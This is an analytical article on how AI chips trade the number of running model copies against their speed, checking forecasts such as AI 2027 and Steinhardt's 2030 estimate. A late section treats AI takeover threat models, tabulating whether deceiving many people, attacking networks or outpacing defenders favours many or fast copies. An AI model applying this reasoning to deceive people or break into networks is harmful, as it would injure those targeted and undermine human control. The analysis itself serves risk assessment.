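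Most of that advantage comes from the weights taking up nearly all of a single H100's memory. On a server with eight chips of either type, the weights take up little of the memory, and the H200's advantage in total output shrinks to about 50 percent. How two chips compare therefore also depends on the size of the model and the number of chips that share it.

Peak FLOP/s overstates the improvement from the GB200 to the GB300. A GB300 rack has 50 percent more peak 4-bit arithmetic than a GB200 rack but no more memory bandwidth, so without drafting it could serve hardly any more long-running agents at 43 tokens per second or faster.

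Artificial Analysis launched AgentPerf with agents per megawatt of measured power as the main result, because power supply increasingly limits AI capacity. The news site Forkast reports that the GB300 rack supported roughly 20 times as many agents per megawatt as the H200 at the slowest target speed. NVIDIA's figures give a ratio of 41 per chip. But peak arithmetic rose less than eightfold, even when comparing the GB300's 4-bit peak with the H200's 8-bit peak, and bandwidth per chip rose by only two thirds.

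Much of the remaining difference probably comes from linking 72 chips together. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the model in the test, has 1.6 trillion weights, which fill 800 GB at half a byte each. This would leave about 41 GB per chip for caches on an eight-chip H200 server and about 276 GB on a GB300 rack. Reading the weights once would take 21 milliseconds on the server and 1.4 on the rack. At 20 tokens per second, each copy needs a new token every 50 milliseconds, so the server would spend about two fifths of its time reading weights before it read any caches. Software tuned for the newer chips may also account for some of the difference.

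### Why capacity grew faster than FLOP/s

Li combined the index with chip sales data in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* and estimated that the world's capacity to run agents grew by a factor of 4.6. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that computing capacity, measured with 8-bit arithmetic, grew by a factor of 2.6 over the same year. Capacity for agents per unit of 8-bit computing capacity therefore rose by about 77 percent.

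A count of copies based on FLOP/s can thus be far too high and still grow too slowly. Suppose it gives 33 times the true number in the first year. If the count then grows 2.6 times and the true number 4.6 times, the count will be 19 times the true number a year later. A forecast based on FLOP/s would put the increase in copies over that year at 160 percent, when the real increase would be 360 percent.

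The increase also exceeded what Epoch AI projected in its May article, which was that inference capacity would grow 3.4-fold a year, in line with total arithmetic capacity. The total memory bandwidth of the world's AI chips was growing faster, at 4.1-fold a year. Epoch AI expected this to help long-context work most while bandwidth remained the bottleneck, but argued that the slower of the two trends would limit the growth of inference capacity in the long run.

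Growth in computing power has slowed since the early years of the AI boom. Total computing power has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *ai chip production*, a dataset of chip shipments. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) puts growth in new sales at a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. Bogaart and colleagues compare this with a roughly sixfold rise in 2023 and add that the evidence for a further slowdown since 2024 is not statistically significant.

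Total bandwidth could outgrow total arithmetic, even though chip designers have improved arithmetic faster for decades. Wing VC's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win* calculates that low-precision arithmetic per chip rose at least 56-fold between the A100 and Rubin, while bandwidth rose only 11-fold, but much of the gain in arithmetic came from switching to numbers with fewer bits. At a fixed precision, bandwidth has kept up with arithmetic in recent generations. Compared with the H100, the H200 has 43 percent more bandwidth and the same arithmetic, and the GB200 has about two and a half times as much of both.

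Rubin breaks this pattern because it has 3.5 times the 8-bit arithmetic of a GB200 chip but less than three times the bandwidth. As Rubin chips make up more of the total, arithmetic may again grow faster than bandwidth, and a forecast based on FLOP/s could start to overstate growth in the number of copies as well as the number itself. Larger groups of linked chips, better software and smaller caches could offset that.

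The supply of HBM also limits capacity by limiting how many chips manufacturers can build. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, describe it as the bottleneck in production, so they based their estimate on projected HBM shipments for 2025 through 2027. They calculated how many GB300-equivalent chips that memory could equip and multiplied by the number of agents each chip can serve, which gave about 1.9 billion simultaneous agents for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

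That total would match 57.5 agents on each of about 33 million chips. If the hardware estimate is near 33 million, Li and Bye's range for today's most capable models works out to one to five agents per chip. Dividing a GB300's peak FLOP/s by the operations Kimi K2.6 needs would give 6,700 agents per chip.

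## What have forecasts assumed about copies and speed?

Li and Bye estimated how many agents the world's chips could run, but what those agents could achieve also depends on their speed. *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research within about two years, has a supplement that models the trade-off between copies and speed. The supplement, *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), calculates both from memory capacity and bandwidth instead of FLOP/s.

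### The two extremes in AI 2027

Dean imagines a chip that a leading AI company designs for itself and uses in 2027. It has 17.8 TB of HBM and 720 TB/s of bandwidth, and it does arithmetic as fast as 100 H100s. The company runs a model equivalent to a dense one with 10 trillion weights, which take up 5 TB at half a byte each. Dean works out two extremes for 1,000 of these chips.

At the slow extreme, every chip holds its own full set of weights. Dean reserves 1.8 TB for other purposes, which leaves 11 TB for caches. A copy with 20,000 tokens of context needs 25 GB of cache, so 440 copies fit on each chip. Each step reads 16 TB of weights and caches in 22 milliseconds, so each copy produces 45 tokens per second.

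At the fast extreme, ten chips share one set of weights and serve only ten copies. They read about 5.3 TB per step at a combined 7,200 TB/s, which gives 1,350 tokens per second. The table's middle row applies the same method to a case Dean does not work out.

| Set-up | Copies on 1,000 chips | Speed (tokens/s) | Throughput (tokens/s) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 440 copies on each chip | 440,000 | 45 | 19.8 million |
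| 100 copies on each group of ten chips | 10,000 | 960 | 9.6 million |
| 10 copies on each group of ten chips | 1,000 | 1,350 | 1.35 million |

Each copy is 30 times faster at the fast extreme, but total throughput falls to about a fifteenth. Averaged over the whole range, each doubling of speed reduces throughput by 42 percent. The measured systems compared earlier all lost more, between 57 and 95 percent per doubling.

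Most of the loss comes from serving only ten copies per group. With 100 copies per group, each would still run at 70 percent of the top speed and the chips' total output would be seven times as high, so few operators would choose to serve only ten.

### Checking the arithmetic

Dean's model is 50,000 numbers wide and has 250 layers. With full multi-head attention, each token would need a key and a value in every layer, each 50,000 numbers long. At half a byte per number, that comes to 12.5 MB per token, or 250 GB for 20,000 tokens, ten times the 25 GB that Dean allows.

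The difference comes from a factor of 0.1 in the notes' formula for the cache, labelled as grouped-query attention, so the tenfold saving is a deliberate assumption. It is reasonable, because grouped-query attention shrinks the cache by a factor of eight in Llama 3 70B and 16 in Llama 3.1 405B.

Another note does contain a mistake. It describes the chip's memory as 360 stacks of 24 GB each, which add up to 8.6 TB, about half the stated capacity. Only 74 copies would fit in that much memory. The 24 GB figure is probably wrong, because Dean lists 64 GB for a similar 16-layer stack. At the same 4 GB per layer, the note's 12-layer stacks should hold 48 GB each, for a total of 17.3 TB.

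Dean multiplies an estimate of 200 billion active weights for GPT-4o by the square root of 1,000, which gives 6.3 trillion, and rounds this up to 10 trillion. Using 6.3 trillion instead would raise the speed at the fast extreme to about 2,100 tokens per second, but would add only about 70 copies per chip at the slow extreme, where caches fill most of the memory.

A more serious omission is the time the chip needs for arithmetic. A dense model with 10 trillion weights needs 20 trillion operations per token, so 440 copies need 8,800 trillion operations per step. At the 8-bit speed of 100 H100s, that takes 44 milliseconds, twice as long as the reading. With 4-bit numbers, at double the speed, it takes 22 milliseconds, the same as the reading. The slow extreme therefore works only if the chip reaches its peak 4-bit speed. At 65 percent of that peak, the share Epoch AI found in practice, each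 copy would produce 29 tokens per second.

A sparse model would ease this problem but need more memory. Dean treats a mixture-of-experts model with 20 trillion weights, of which 2.5 trillion are active, as equivalent to the dense one. The sparse model needs a quarter of the arithmetic, but its weights take up 10 TB, so only 240 copies would fit on each chip.

### With a coding agent's context

A note suggests that Dean chose 20,000 tokens because it was typical of requests to OpenAI in early 2025. The median request in the AgentX coding sessions was seven times as long. That median may overstate what agents generally need, because the benchmark includes only sessions with at least 20 requests, according to SemiAnalysis' *AgentX Methodology and Datasets*. But the long research tasks Dean has in mind are probably more like those sessions than like short ones.

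The next table repeats the memory calculation for the slow extreme. The last row assumes latent attention with 576 numbers per token per layer, as in DeepSeek-V3, and half a byte of storage for each number.

| Attention | Context (tokens) | Cache per copy | Copies that fit on 1,000 chips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grouped-query, as Dean assumes | 20,000 | 25 GB | 440,000 |
| Full multi-head | 20,000 | 250 GB | 44,000 |
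| Grouped-query | 142,000 | 178 GB | 62,000 |
| Full multi-head | 142,000 | 1,775 GB | 6,200 |
| Latent | 142,000 | 10 GB | 1,080,000 |

Cache size affects the number of copies more than any other assumption in Dean's calculation. At the same context length, the count ranges from 6,200 to more than a million, depending on the type of attention.

The last figure is optimistic because a model this wide might need a longer compressed list. With a list four times as long, about 270,000 copies would fit. The chips also can't do arithmetic fast enough to run a million copies at a useful speed. Even at peak 4-bit speed, a chip can produce only about 19,800 tokens per second with a dense model of this size, so 1,080 copies would get 18 tokens per second each. At 45 tokens per second each, a chip could again run at most 440 copies, and fewer once the extra work of latent attention is counted. A compressed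 cache could therefore make up for the longer context, but a dense model could not go much beyond Dean's original figure.

Long contexts also reduce the share of total throughput lost by running fewer, faster copies. With Dean's grouped-query cache and 142,000 tokens of context, the slow extreme produces 2.8 million tokens per second in total. The fast extreme still runs 1,000 copies at about 1,060 tokens per second each, because caches are a small part of the data it reads from memory. It keeps 38 percent of the slow extreme's throughput instead of 7 percent.

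### Communication between chips

At the slow extreme, each chip runs the whole model alone, so it exchanges no results with other chips. The fast extreme needs ten chips to work together, and Dean assumes that the connections between them cause no delay. Dean acknowledges that the curves between the extremes do not fully account for communication, but is "relatively confident" that fully accounting for it would not change them much.

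Measurements on H200s suggest that Dean's fast extreme of 1,350 tokens per second is too high. That speed allows 0.74 milliseconds per token in total. With two exchanges in each of 250 layers, every token needs 500. The best method tested on eight H200s took 2.4 microseconds per exchange, or 1.2 milliseconds per token. Adding that to the 0.74 milliseconds lowers the speed to about 515 tokens per second. With standard software, at 5.1 microseconds per exchange, it drops to about 300.

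Drafting could recover much of the lost speed. Dean counts passes through the model, so a method that yields three tokens per pass would bring the speed back to between 900 and 1,500 tokens per second. The fast extreme is plausible in generated tokens per second, but not in passes per second with the delays measured so far.

### The mix Dean chose

Dean expects the leading company to use 6 percent of its computing power to run AI researchers, with a balance somewhere between many slow copies and a few fast ones. Dean chose this balance by guessing, naively in Dean's own description, that the company would value the number of copies and their speed about equally. The model shrinks during 2027 because the scenario includes very fast progress in algorithms.

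The last column compares the arithmetic this would take with the chips' peak 4-bit speed, treating the model as dense.

| 2027 | Chips | Weights | Copies | Speed (tokens/s) | Share of peak arithmetic needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First quarter | 4,000 | 10 trillion | 300,000 | 230 | 87% |
| Second quarter | 6,000 | 10 trillion | 400,000 | 290 | 98% |
| Third quarter | 8,000 | 5 trillion | 500,000 | 360 | 57% |
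| Fourth quarter | 10,000 | 2 trillion | 600,000 | 430 | 26% |

The memory calculation allows the first row if every four chips share a set of weights. Each group then serves 300 copies and reads 12.5 TB per step at 2,880 TB/s, which gives 230 tokens per second. Communication between the four chips would lower that to 145–180. Arithmetic is again a tight limit for the first half of the year, since the chips would have to run at 87 or 98 percent of their peak, which no real system does. A sparse model would avoid that limit, and by the end of the year the smaller model is well within it.

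Context length matters more. With caches the size of a coding agent's, the same groups of four chips could run 300,000 copies at about 49 tokens per second each, or 42,000 copies at 230, before any delay for exchanges. A more compact cache would recover some or all of the difference.

The forecast's summary gives a higher figure for the end of 2027, about a million copies, each running at 500 words (roughly 670 tokens) per second. That is 2.6 times the total output in the table's last row. The difference may arise because the summary describes the last weeks of the year and the table gives an average for the quarter, but anyone quoting the forecast should check which figure they are using.

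### Dean's chips and the hardware of late 2026

Dean's imagined chip has 60 times the area of an H100, so the fairest comparison is with a whole rack. Compared with Dean's chip, a GB300 rack has somewhat more memory, 20 percent less bandwidth and nearly three times the 4-bit arithmetic speed, according to Epoch AI's figures. A rack of 72 Rubin chips has the same memory as the GB300 rack and about 1,380 TB/s of bandwidth, nearly twice what Dean assumed.

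With Dean's model and grouped-query cache, 1,000 Rubin racks could hold about 78,000 coding agents and run each at up to 73 tokens per second. The chips Dean assumed could hold 62,000 agents and run each at up to 45 tokens per second. The hardware assumption was therefore reasonable and, if anything, too cautious. The number of chips is also realistic, since NVIDIA had sold about 48,000 racks' worth of GB200 and GB300 chips by the end of 2025.

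Dean was less accurate about the form the hardware would take. He expected a single chip the size of 60 H100s, but OpenAI's Jalapeño is nothing like that and draws half as much power as one GB300. Dean also expected a version of Rubin with 768 GB of memory and 19.2 TB/s of bandwidth to be in wide use in 2027. The current Rubin has that bandwidth but only 288 GB of memory, which favours fast copies over numerous ones. The 72 chips in a rack also have to exchange data with each other, which Dean's single large chip would not need to do.

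Dean's speeds are harder to match than the memory figures. Leading models ran at about 30 to 60 tokens per second for ordinary users in spring 2026. On GB200 racks, the listed results for DeepSeek V4 Pro stop at 200 tokens per second, and throughput per chip at that speed was 5 percent of what it was at 100 tokens per second. Running hundreds of thousands of copies at an average of 230 tokens per second would have been very expensive on that hardware.

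Newer systems bring it closer. Amazon reports 400 tokens per second for Ergo on Trainium3. Koparkar (2026), in *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt*, reports that coding agents cost as little as one thirty-fifth as much per token on Vera Rubin as on GB300, the largest gain in NVIDIA's own tests. But the models in these comparisons use far fewer weights per token than Dean's 10 trillion, so the results don't show that a model of that size could run at 230 tokens per second.

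### Steinhardt's forecast for 2030

In *What will GPT 2030 look like*, Steinhardt (2023) forecast how fast a large language model would run in 2030 and how many copies of it would run. The median forecast for speed was five times that of human thinking, with a range from half to 20 times. Steinhardt puts human thinking at 380 words per minute, or about 8.4 tokens per second, so five times that is roughly 42 tokens per second. Leading models had reached this speed by spring 2026.

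Steinhardt estimates the number of copies from training compute. GPT-3 took 3.1 × 10²³ operations to train and needs 3.5 × 10¹¹ per token, so the compute used to train it could generate about 900 billion tokens. At human speed, that is 3,400 years of uninterrupted thinking. For a 2030 model, Steinhardt projects 1.8 million years, with a range from 400,000 to 10 million. Most of the increase comes from training on more data, which increases the compute needed to train the model but not to run it.

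Steinhardt describes 1.8 million copies each doing a year's work in 2.4 months. This requires enough hardware to do as much computation in 2.4 months as the entire training run used. If training takes 1.2 years, the longest Steinhardt assumes, the chips used for training could run 1.5 million copies at human speed or 300,000 at five times human speed.

Steinhardt's count leaves out memory and context. This omission probably matters more than the 25-fold range that Steinhardt gives. On the GB200 rack with long contexts, the count based on peak arithmetic was more than a hundred times too high. Steinhardt's count starts from the arithmetic that chips actually perform in training, but even if that is only 40 percent of peak, the count would still be more than 40 times too high.

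For speed, Steinhardt used the 2022 scaling argument that cutting throughput by a factor of k can make each copy k² times faster. With k = 5, the model would run at 125 times human speed, or about 1,040 tokens per second, and keep a fifth of its throughput. Each doubling of speed would reduce throughput by only 29 percent, even less than in Dean's forecast. This is optimistic compared with the InferenceX tests, where making each copy ten times faster cut throughput about thirtyfold in one set-up. Steinhardt's rule would give a factor of 3.2.

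The original post also overstated the number of fast copies. It described 360,000 copies, a fifth of the original 1.8 million, each doing a year's work in three days. But if each copy is 25 times faster and total output falls to a fifth, only one copy in 125 can remain, which leaves 14,400. Steinhardt corrected the error after Tom Davidson pointed it out.

Steinhardt did see a reason the rule might become less favourable. The post tracks how fast a chip could run one copy when many chips share the work efficiently, measured as the chip's bandwidth cubed divided by its arithmetic speed squared. By this measure, the H100 was 12 times worse than the best A100. Much of that drop comes from comparing 8-bit arithmetic on the H100 with 16-bit arithmetic on the A100, but a threefold drop remains with 16-bit arithmetic on both. Rubin reverses part of the decline, scoring about three times as high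 as the H100 at 8 bits. The measure excludes the fixed delays between chips, which make the rule fail at high speeds.

### Epoch AI's count of agents

If Li and Bye's estimate is about 33 million GB300 chips, those chips could do roughly as much 8-bit arithmetic as 80 million H100s. Dean projected that the world would have the equivalent of 100 million H100s by the end of 2027, so the two forecasts differ little on the amount of hardware.

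Dean's 600,000 copies run on about 1 percent of the world's computing power, while Li and Bye calculate what all the new chips could support. A hundred times as much computing power would run 60 million of Dean's copies at 430 tokens per second each. Li estimates 30 to 170 million agents for the most capable current models, according to Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Dean's 60 million copies would fall within that range, but they would be much faster than most of today's agents.

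Li and Bye count an hour of an agent's time as an hour of a person's. An agent that runs day and night works 168 hours a week, 4.2 times as many as a full-time employee, so their range corresponds to about 140 to 700 million human workers. They mention that agents can work much faster than people but do not include this speed in the comparison.

Longer contexts and faster serving reduce the number of agents each chip can run, and therefore the total count. The estimate of 1.9 billion agents for DeepSeek V4 Pro is consistent with the AgentPerf result, which was measured with shorter contexts and at a lower speed than the AgentX result. At the 21 sessions per chip measured in AgentX, 33 million chips would run about 700 million agents.

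The choice of model makes a much larger difference. For Claude Fable 5, an earlier version of Anthropic's current leading model, the estimate is 30 to 60 million agents, one sixtieth to one thirtieth of the figure for DeepSeek V4 Pro on the same hardware. Anthropic does not publish the model's size or cache design, so outsiders cannot check this estimate by calculating from the hardware's specifications, as they can with Dean's.

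## When are a few fast copies worth more than many slow ones?

Dean's 1,000 imagined chips could run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens per second each, or 1,000 copies at 1,350 each. The slow set-up produces almost 15 times as many tokens in total, so it finishes many unrelated jobs almost 15 times as fast. For a single large job, the better choice depends on how much of the work has to happen in order.

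### One job with a chain in it

Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the time that n copies need for a job if a share s of it consists of steps that each depend on the one before. One copy works through the chain while the others wait, and all n copies share the rest. If each copy runs at speed v,

time ∝ (s + (1 − s)/n) ÷ v

Setting the times of a slow group and a fast group equal gives the serial share at which they tie. With r for the ratio of their speeds,

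s ÷ (1 − s) = (1/n_fast − r/n_slow) ÷ (r − 1)

For Dean's two groups, r is 30 and the break-even share is 0.0032 percent. In a job of a billion tokens, the fast group finishes first if the chain is longer than about 32,000 tokens. The median AgentX session has 43 turns, or about 19,000 tokens at 444 tokens per turn. Two such sessions, the second building on the first, would form a chain of about 38,000 tokens, which is long enough for the fast group to finish first.

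The table shows how long a billion-token job would take. It includes the middle set-up from the earlier comparison (10,000 copies at 960 tokens per second) and a mixed set-up. In the mixed set-up, ten of the 1,000 chips run ten fast copies, one of which handles the chain. The other 990 chips run slow copies that do the rest of the work.

| Serial share | Length of chain (tokens) | 440,000 slow copies | 10,000 medium copies | 1,000 fast copies | Mixed |
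| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 51 seconds | 104 seconds | 12 minutes | 51 seconds |
| 0.0032% | 32,000 | 13 minutes | 2.3 minutes | 13 minutes | 1.2 minutes |
| 0.1% | 1 million | 6.2 hours | 19 minutes | 25 minutes | 13 minutes |
| 1% | 10 million | 62 hours | 2.9 hours | 2.3 hours | 2.1 hours |
| 10% | 100 million | 26 days | 29 hours | 21 hours | 21 hours |

The mixed set-up is at least as quick as the others in every row, and it gives up only 1 percent of the slow copies. So although the slow group does very badly once there is a chain of any length, that is a weak argument for making every copy fast.

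Delays between chips have little effect on this result. At the 515 tokens per second that measured delays would allow, the fast group would need a serial share of about 0.009 percent to outperform the slow group.

More seriously, Amdahl's law assumes that the rest of the job can be divided perfectly. Each of the 440,000 copies would get about 2,300 tokens of work, or five turns of a coding agent, and would first have to read enough to understand its part. Real subtasks are longer and contain their own chains of sequential steps, which favours the medium copies. However, the law describes only one job at a time. An operator with thousands of jobs can give waiting copies other work, and then total output matters more than how soon any one job finishes.

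### Waiting for tools and people

A faster model does not speed up an agent's tools. Generating a 444-token answer takes 9.9 seconds at 45 tokens per second and a third of a second at 1,350. If a 5-second tool call follows, the whole turn takes 14.9 seconds for the slow copy and 5.3 for the fast one. The fast copy generates tokens 30 times as quickly but finishes the turn only 2.8 times as quickly, and even instant generation would raise that only to 3. If every turn includes such a tool call, the break-even serial share for Dean's two groups rises from 0.003 percent to about 0.06 percent.

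Alderson, who has spent much of a career making software faster, gives a similar example that includes a human reviewer, using rough illustrative figures rather than measurements. At 50 tokens per second, a turn takes 40 seconds of generation, 15 of tool calls and 10 of human review. A model five times as fast cuts the turn from 65 seconds to 33. Without the reviewer, the turn would shrink from 55 seconds to 23, making the agent 2.4 times as fast instead of about twice.

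Few sources measure what share of their time agents spend waiting. In the Microsoft data described earlier, the research agent's model would be working about half of the time if users never paused, so even infinitely fast generation could at most double that agent's pace. With the median gap of 3.84 seconds in AgentX, switching from the slower of Dean's two speeds to the faster would make an agent about 3.3 times as fast. But medians overstate the fast copy's advantage, because a few long calls make up most of the time agents spend waiting for tools. EPCC's *TEAS Bench* (2026), a benchmark from researchers in Edinburgh and London, reports model time and tool time separately. It measures the whole system because tool calls depend on the server's ordinary processor, which a faster AI chip doesn't speed up.

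The AI chips can keep working while agents wait for their tools. In the 5-second example, a fast agent generates for only 6 percent of each turn, so other agents can use its place in the batch the rest of the time. Dean's 1,000 fast places could therefore serve about 16,000 agents, though each would still wait 5 seconds for its tool. The chips have ample memory for the agents' caches.

### What happens when agents split the work

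Amdahl's law leaves out the effort of dividing a job and combining the results. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, measured how much this matters in 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. They compared a single agent with small teams that had the same tools, instructions and total budget of reasoning rounds. Some teams had a lead agent that coordinated the others, some had agents that debated each other, and some had both. In the simplest teams, the agents worked alone and a program joined their answers without comparing them.

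| Task | Success of a single agent | Best team, relative change | Worst team, relative change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 32% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 63% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | −39% | −70% |

The financial questions were easy to divide, since one agent could read regulatory filings while another looked at news and a third at a company's operations. Crafting an object in Minecraft takes a few steps in a fixed order, but the teams split these into separate assignments, such as looking up a recipe that any agent could have found instantly. Overall, the teams averaged 0.3 percent worse than a single agent.

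Kim and colleagues also found that teams tended to lose once a single agent succeeded more than about 45 percent of the time, because there was less left to gain and the overhead of coordination was just as large. The office tasks are a partial exception. The models in the study, up to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are now well behind the best, so given this threshold, teams of current models would probably gain less on the same tasks. Harder tasks would restore some of the room for improvement. The results for bug fixing and command-line work are less certain than the others because each set-up attempted only 20 tasks.

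The teams used between 1.6 and 6.2 times as many tokens as a single agent to reach the same performance. This reduces the main advantage of slow copies, which is their higher output. Dean's slow set-up produces almost fifteen times as much output as the fast one, but an overhead of 6.2 times would cut that lead to about 2.4 times. Much larger teams might need even more messages, or fewer per agent if the work divides cleanly.

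Copies can also work on the same problem without communicating. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) compared spending a fixed number of tokens on one long run with splitting them equally among ten short runs. They tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 and counted a problem as solved if any run solved it. The short runs did better on all five benchmarks, by 28 percentage points on medical questions and 19 on expert-level questions from many fields, but by only 3 to 6 points on mathematics, programming and command-line tasks, where the model works with tools over many steps.

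On those three benchmarks, ten short runs did better than one long run only when the total budget was several million tokens or more. With smaller budgets, each short run had only a tenth of the tokens, which was too few to make much progress. Newer models also gained less from splitting the budget. Three of them, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, solved fewer of the mathematics problems in ten short runs than in one long run, though there were only 12 problems.

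The scoring favours the short runs because it assumes that someone can tell which of ten answers is right, which is easy for a program with good tests but hard for medical advice. The long runs also often left part of their budget unused because the software ended a run when the model kept repeating the same answer.

*Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) also found that independent attempts beat attempts made one after another. The paper considers three possible reasons: combining several answers helps, long contexts hurt performance, and a model explores less when it sees its earlier answers. None of these applies when one step needs the result of the previous one, so the finding is weak evidence about research with long chains of dependent steps.

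These experiments understate what an operator gives up for speed. Comparing ten short runs with one long run is fair if a copy can run ten times as fast with no loss of total output. But in the InferenceX example, a tenfold increase in speed left each chip serving about 1/300 as many copies, so the operator was choosing between one long run and about 300 short ones.

### How much is another copy worth?

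In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom named the two ends of this trade-off. A speed superintelligence can do what a human mind can do, but much faster, according to EA Forum's *Speed superintelligence*. EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence* defines the other kind as many smaller intellects that together far outperform any existing system across many fields. Bostrom expected the collective kind to do best at tasks that can be broken into parts, and thought either kind could eventually produce the other.

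*Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, argues that a fast mind can do almost anything that a comparable group can. It can do the parts of a task one after another, without having to exchange messages. A person working at ten times the normal speed would find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching at once would be only slightly quicker than one.

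The argument holds if the fast mind and the group have the same total output. On a fixed set of chips they do not, and a fast group with a fifteenth of the output cannot do all the slow group's work one part at a time. The guide itself notes another exception, that groups of people bring varied knowledge and approaches. Copies of one model share the same weights, so they probably offer less variety than a human team, although different instructions and contexts provide some. Organization also matters. In a 2010 study by Woolley and colleagues, described in AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence*, a group's performance depended more on its members' ability to coordinate than on their average or highest intelligence.

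Forecasters who model automated AI research, among them Tom Davidson and the team behind AI 2027, usually express the disadvantage of numbers as a discount on parallel labour. They raise the amount of labour to a power λ below 1. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) presents the AI 2027 team's newer model, which uses a λ of about 0.5 for coding. Quadrupling the number of equally fast workers then only doubles progress. If speed counts in full and only numbers are discounted,

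pace of research ∝ v × n^λ

At λ = 0.5, Dean's 1,000 fast copies would make 1.4 times as much progress as the 440,000 slow ones, but the 10,000 medium copies would make 3.2 times as much as the slow ones. The medium copies would make more progress than either the fast or the slow ones for any λ between about 0.15 and 0.81.

The discount also gives a rule for the best speed. In the memory formula for long-running agents, the number of copies a rack can run at speed v is proportional to (1 − v/v_max)/v, where v_max is the top speed. Putting this into the formula for the pace of research and maximizing gives

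best speed = (1 − λ) × v_max

With λ = 0.5, the developer should run its AI researchers at half the top speed. For Kimi K2.6 on a GB200 rack, that would mean about 170 agents running at 335 tokens per second each. For GLM 5.3, where the measured line implied a top speed of about 300, it would mean 150 tokens per second. With λ = 0.7, the best speeds drop to about 200 for Kimi and 90 for GLM. All of these speeds are faster than ordinary commercial service in spring 2026 but well below what the hardware can reach with a single copy. Time spent waiting for tools would lower the best speed further.

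No one has measured λ for AI researchers. Estimates draw on human research teams, and AIs might lose less by working in parallel because they can share a cache and follow a common plan exactly. The token overheads that Kim and colleagues found suggest the agents of 2025, at least, had no such advantage. λ is also unlikely to stay constant from ten copies to a million. Once a developer has hundreds of thousands of copies, it has already used the best ways to divide the work, and another doubling may add less than earlier ones did.

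Commenters on the reading-group guide debated a historical version of this question. One counted significant scientific advances and found that the number per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, about as much as the number of scientists grew. The commenter blamed organization, since scientists can read only a tiny part of what others publish. Others replied that earlier scientists had made the easy discoveries. If organization is the cause, adding copies helps little, but speed still helps. If the problems have become harder, fast copies would face the same difficulty.

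The gain also shrinks when AI speeds up only part of the work. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, uses a standard economic formula in which output is code raised to one power times everything else raised to another. The powers depend on how researchers divide their time. If half of the work is coding, eight times as much code raises a researcher's output 2.8-fold. Amdahl's law gives only 1.8-fold because, under that law, extra code cannot make up for a shortage of anything else.

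Dean expects the preferred mix to shift slightly towards speed in 2028, partly because each additional copy will add less. Dean offers no data for this judgment, which is about AI research and may not hold for a company that sells its copies' time to customers. Dean also projects that the leading company will devote 35 percent of its computing power to experiments by late 2027 and only 6 percent to running AI researchers, since more researchers would leave too little computing power for the experiments they want to run. Fast copies would also be short of computing power for experiments.

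Experts disagree widely about how much a million AIs, each better than the best human researchers, would accelerate AI progress, according to *the software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. They disagree in part about how much the millionth copy would add, though other assumptions also account for some of the disagreement.

### Which activities reward numbers, and which reward speed?

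The argument that human-level AIs could overpower humanity relies on their being both numerous and fast, but Dean's hardware can't support both at once. If 440,000 copies each ran at 1,350 tokens per second, they would produce 30 times as many tokens as that hardware can. How much a group of AIs loses by having to choose between numbers and speed depends on what it is trying to do.

| Activity | What helps most | Why |
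| --- | --- | --- |
| Persuading or deceiving many people | Numbers | People read and reply at their own pace |
| Attacking many computer networks at once | Numbers | Each target is a separate job |
| Getting through one well-defended network | Speed | Each step depends on what the last one found |
| Responding to defenders | Speed | A late response may be useless |
| Planning and theoretical research | Speed, with some numbers | Long chains of reasoning, with room to explore alternatives |
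| Experiments, manufacturing, construction | Neither, beyond a point | Materials, machines and people set the pace |

In a conversation, a model that already writes faster than a person can read gains little from more speed, except when it thinks before answering. Steinhardt estimates that even slow copies, at 45 tokens per second, think five times as fast as people, and that copies at 1,350 tokens per second would think 160 times as fast. A token is only a loose measure of thought, but slow copies still keep a considerable lead in any activity where they compete against people.

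Hacking can favor either a few fast copies or many slow ones. McFadyen and colleagues report a test called The Last Ones, which simulates an attack on a network with 32 milestones on the way to a final goal. Extra copies help search for weaknesses in such an attack, but some steps must wait for earlier ones, since attackers have to steal a password before they can use it. An operator targeting thousands of poorly defended networks would do better with many slow copies.

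Speed gives the largest advantage when the other side still has to decide how to respond. Companies and governments usually react much more slowly than the people in them, as *Superintelligence 5* points out, but they can prepare. A shop employee can stop a thief at once because the shop decided in advance what to do. A faster attacker therefore gains little against defenders who have automated their response to a known kind of attack, and would gain far more if they had to call a meeting first.

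Physical work limits both a few fast copies and many slow ones. A fast copy can design a factory sooner, and a thousand slow copies can produce a thousand designs, but either way the concrete needs time to set. AIs that depend on people to build things or run laboratories would also have to recruit and direct those people, and having more copies helps with that.

### Moving along the trade-off on the same chips

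A group of AIs, or the company that runs them, can switch between many slow copies and a few fast ones as they go. Serving software can change which copies run from one pass to the next, and a pass takes about 23 milliseconds on a GB200 rack full of long-running agents. If the software pauses 2,500 of the 2,600 agents, the remaining 100 speed up from about 42 to roughly 425 tokens per second each. The paused agents' caches can stay in memory, so the operator can reverse the change just as quickly.

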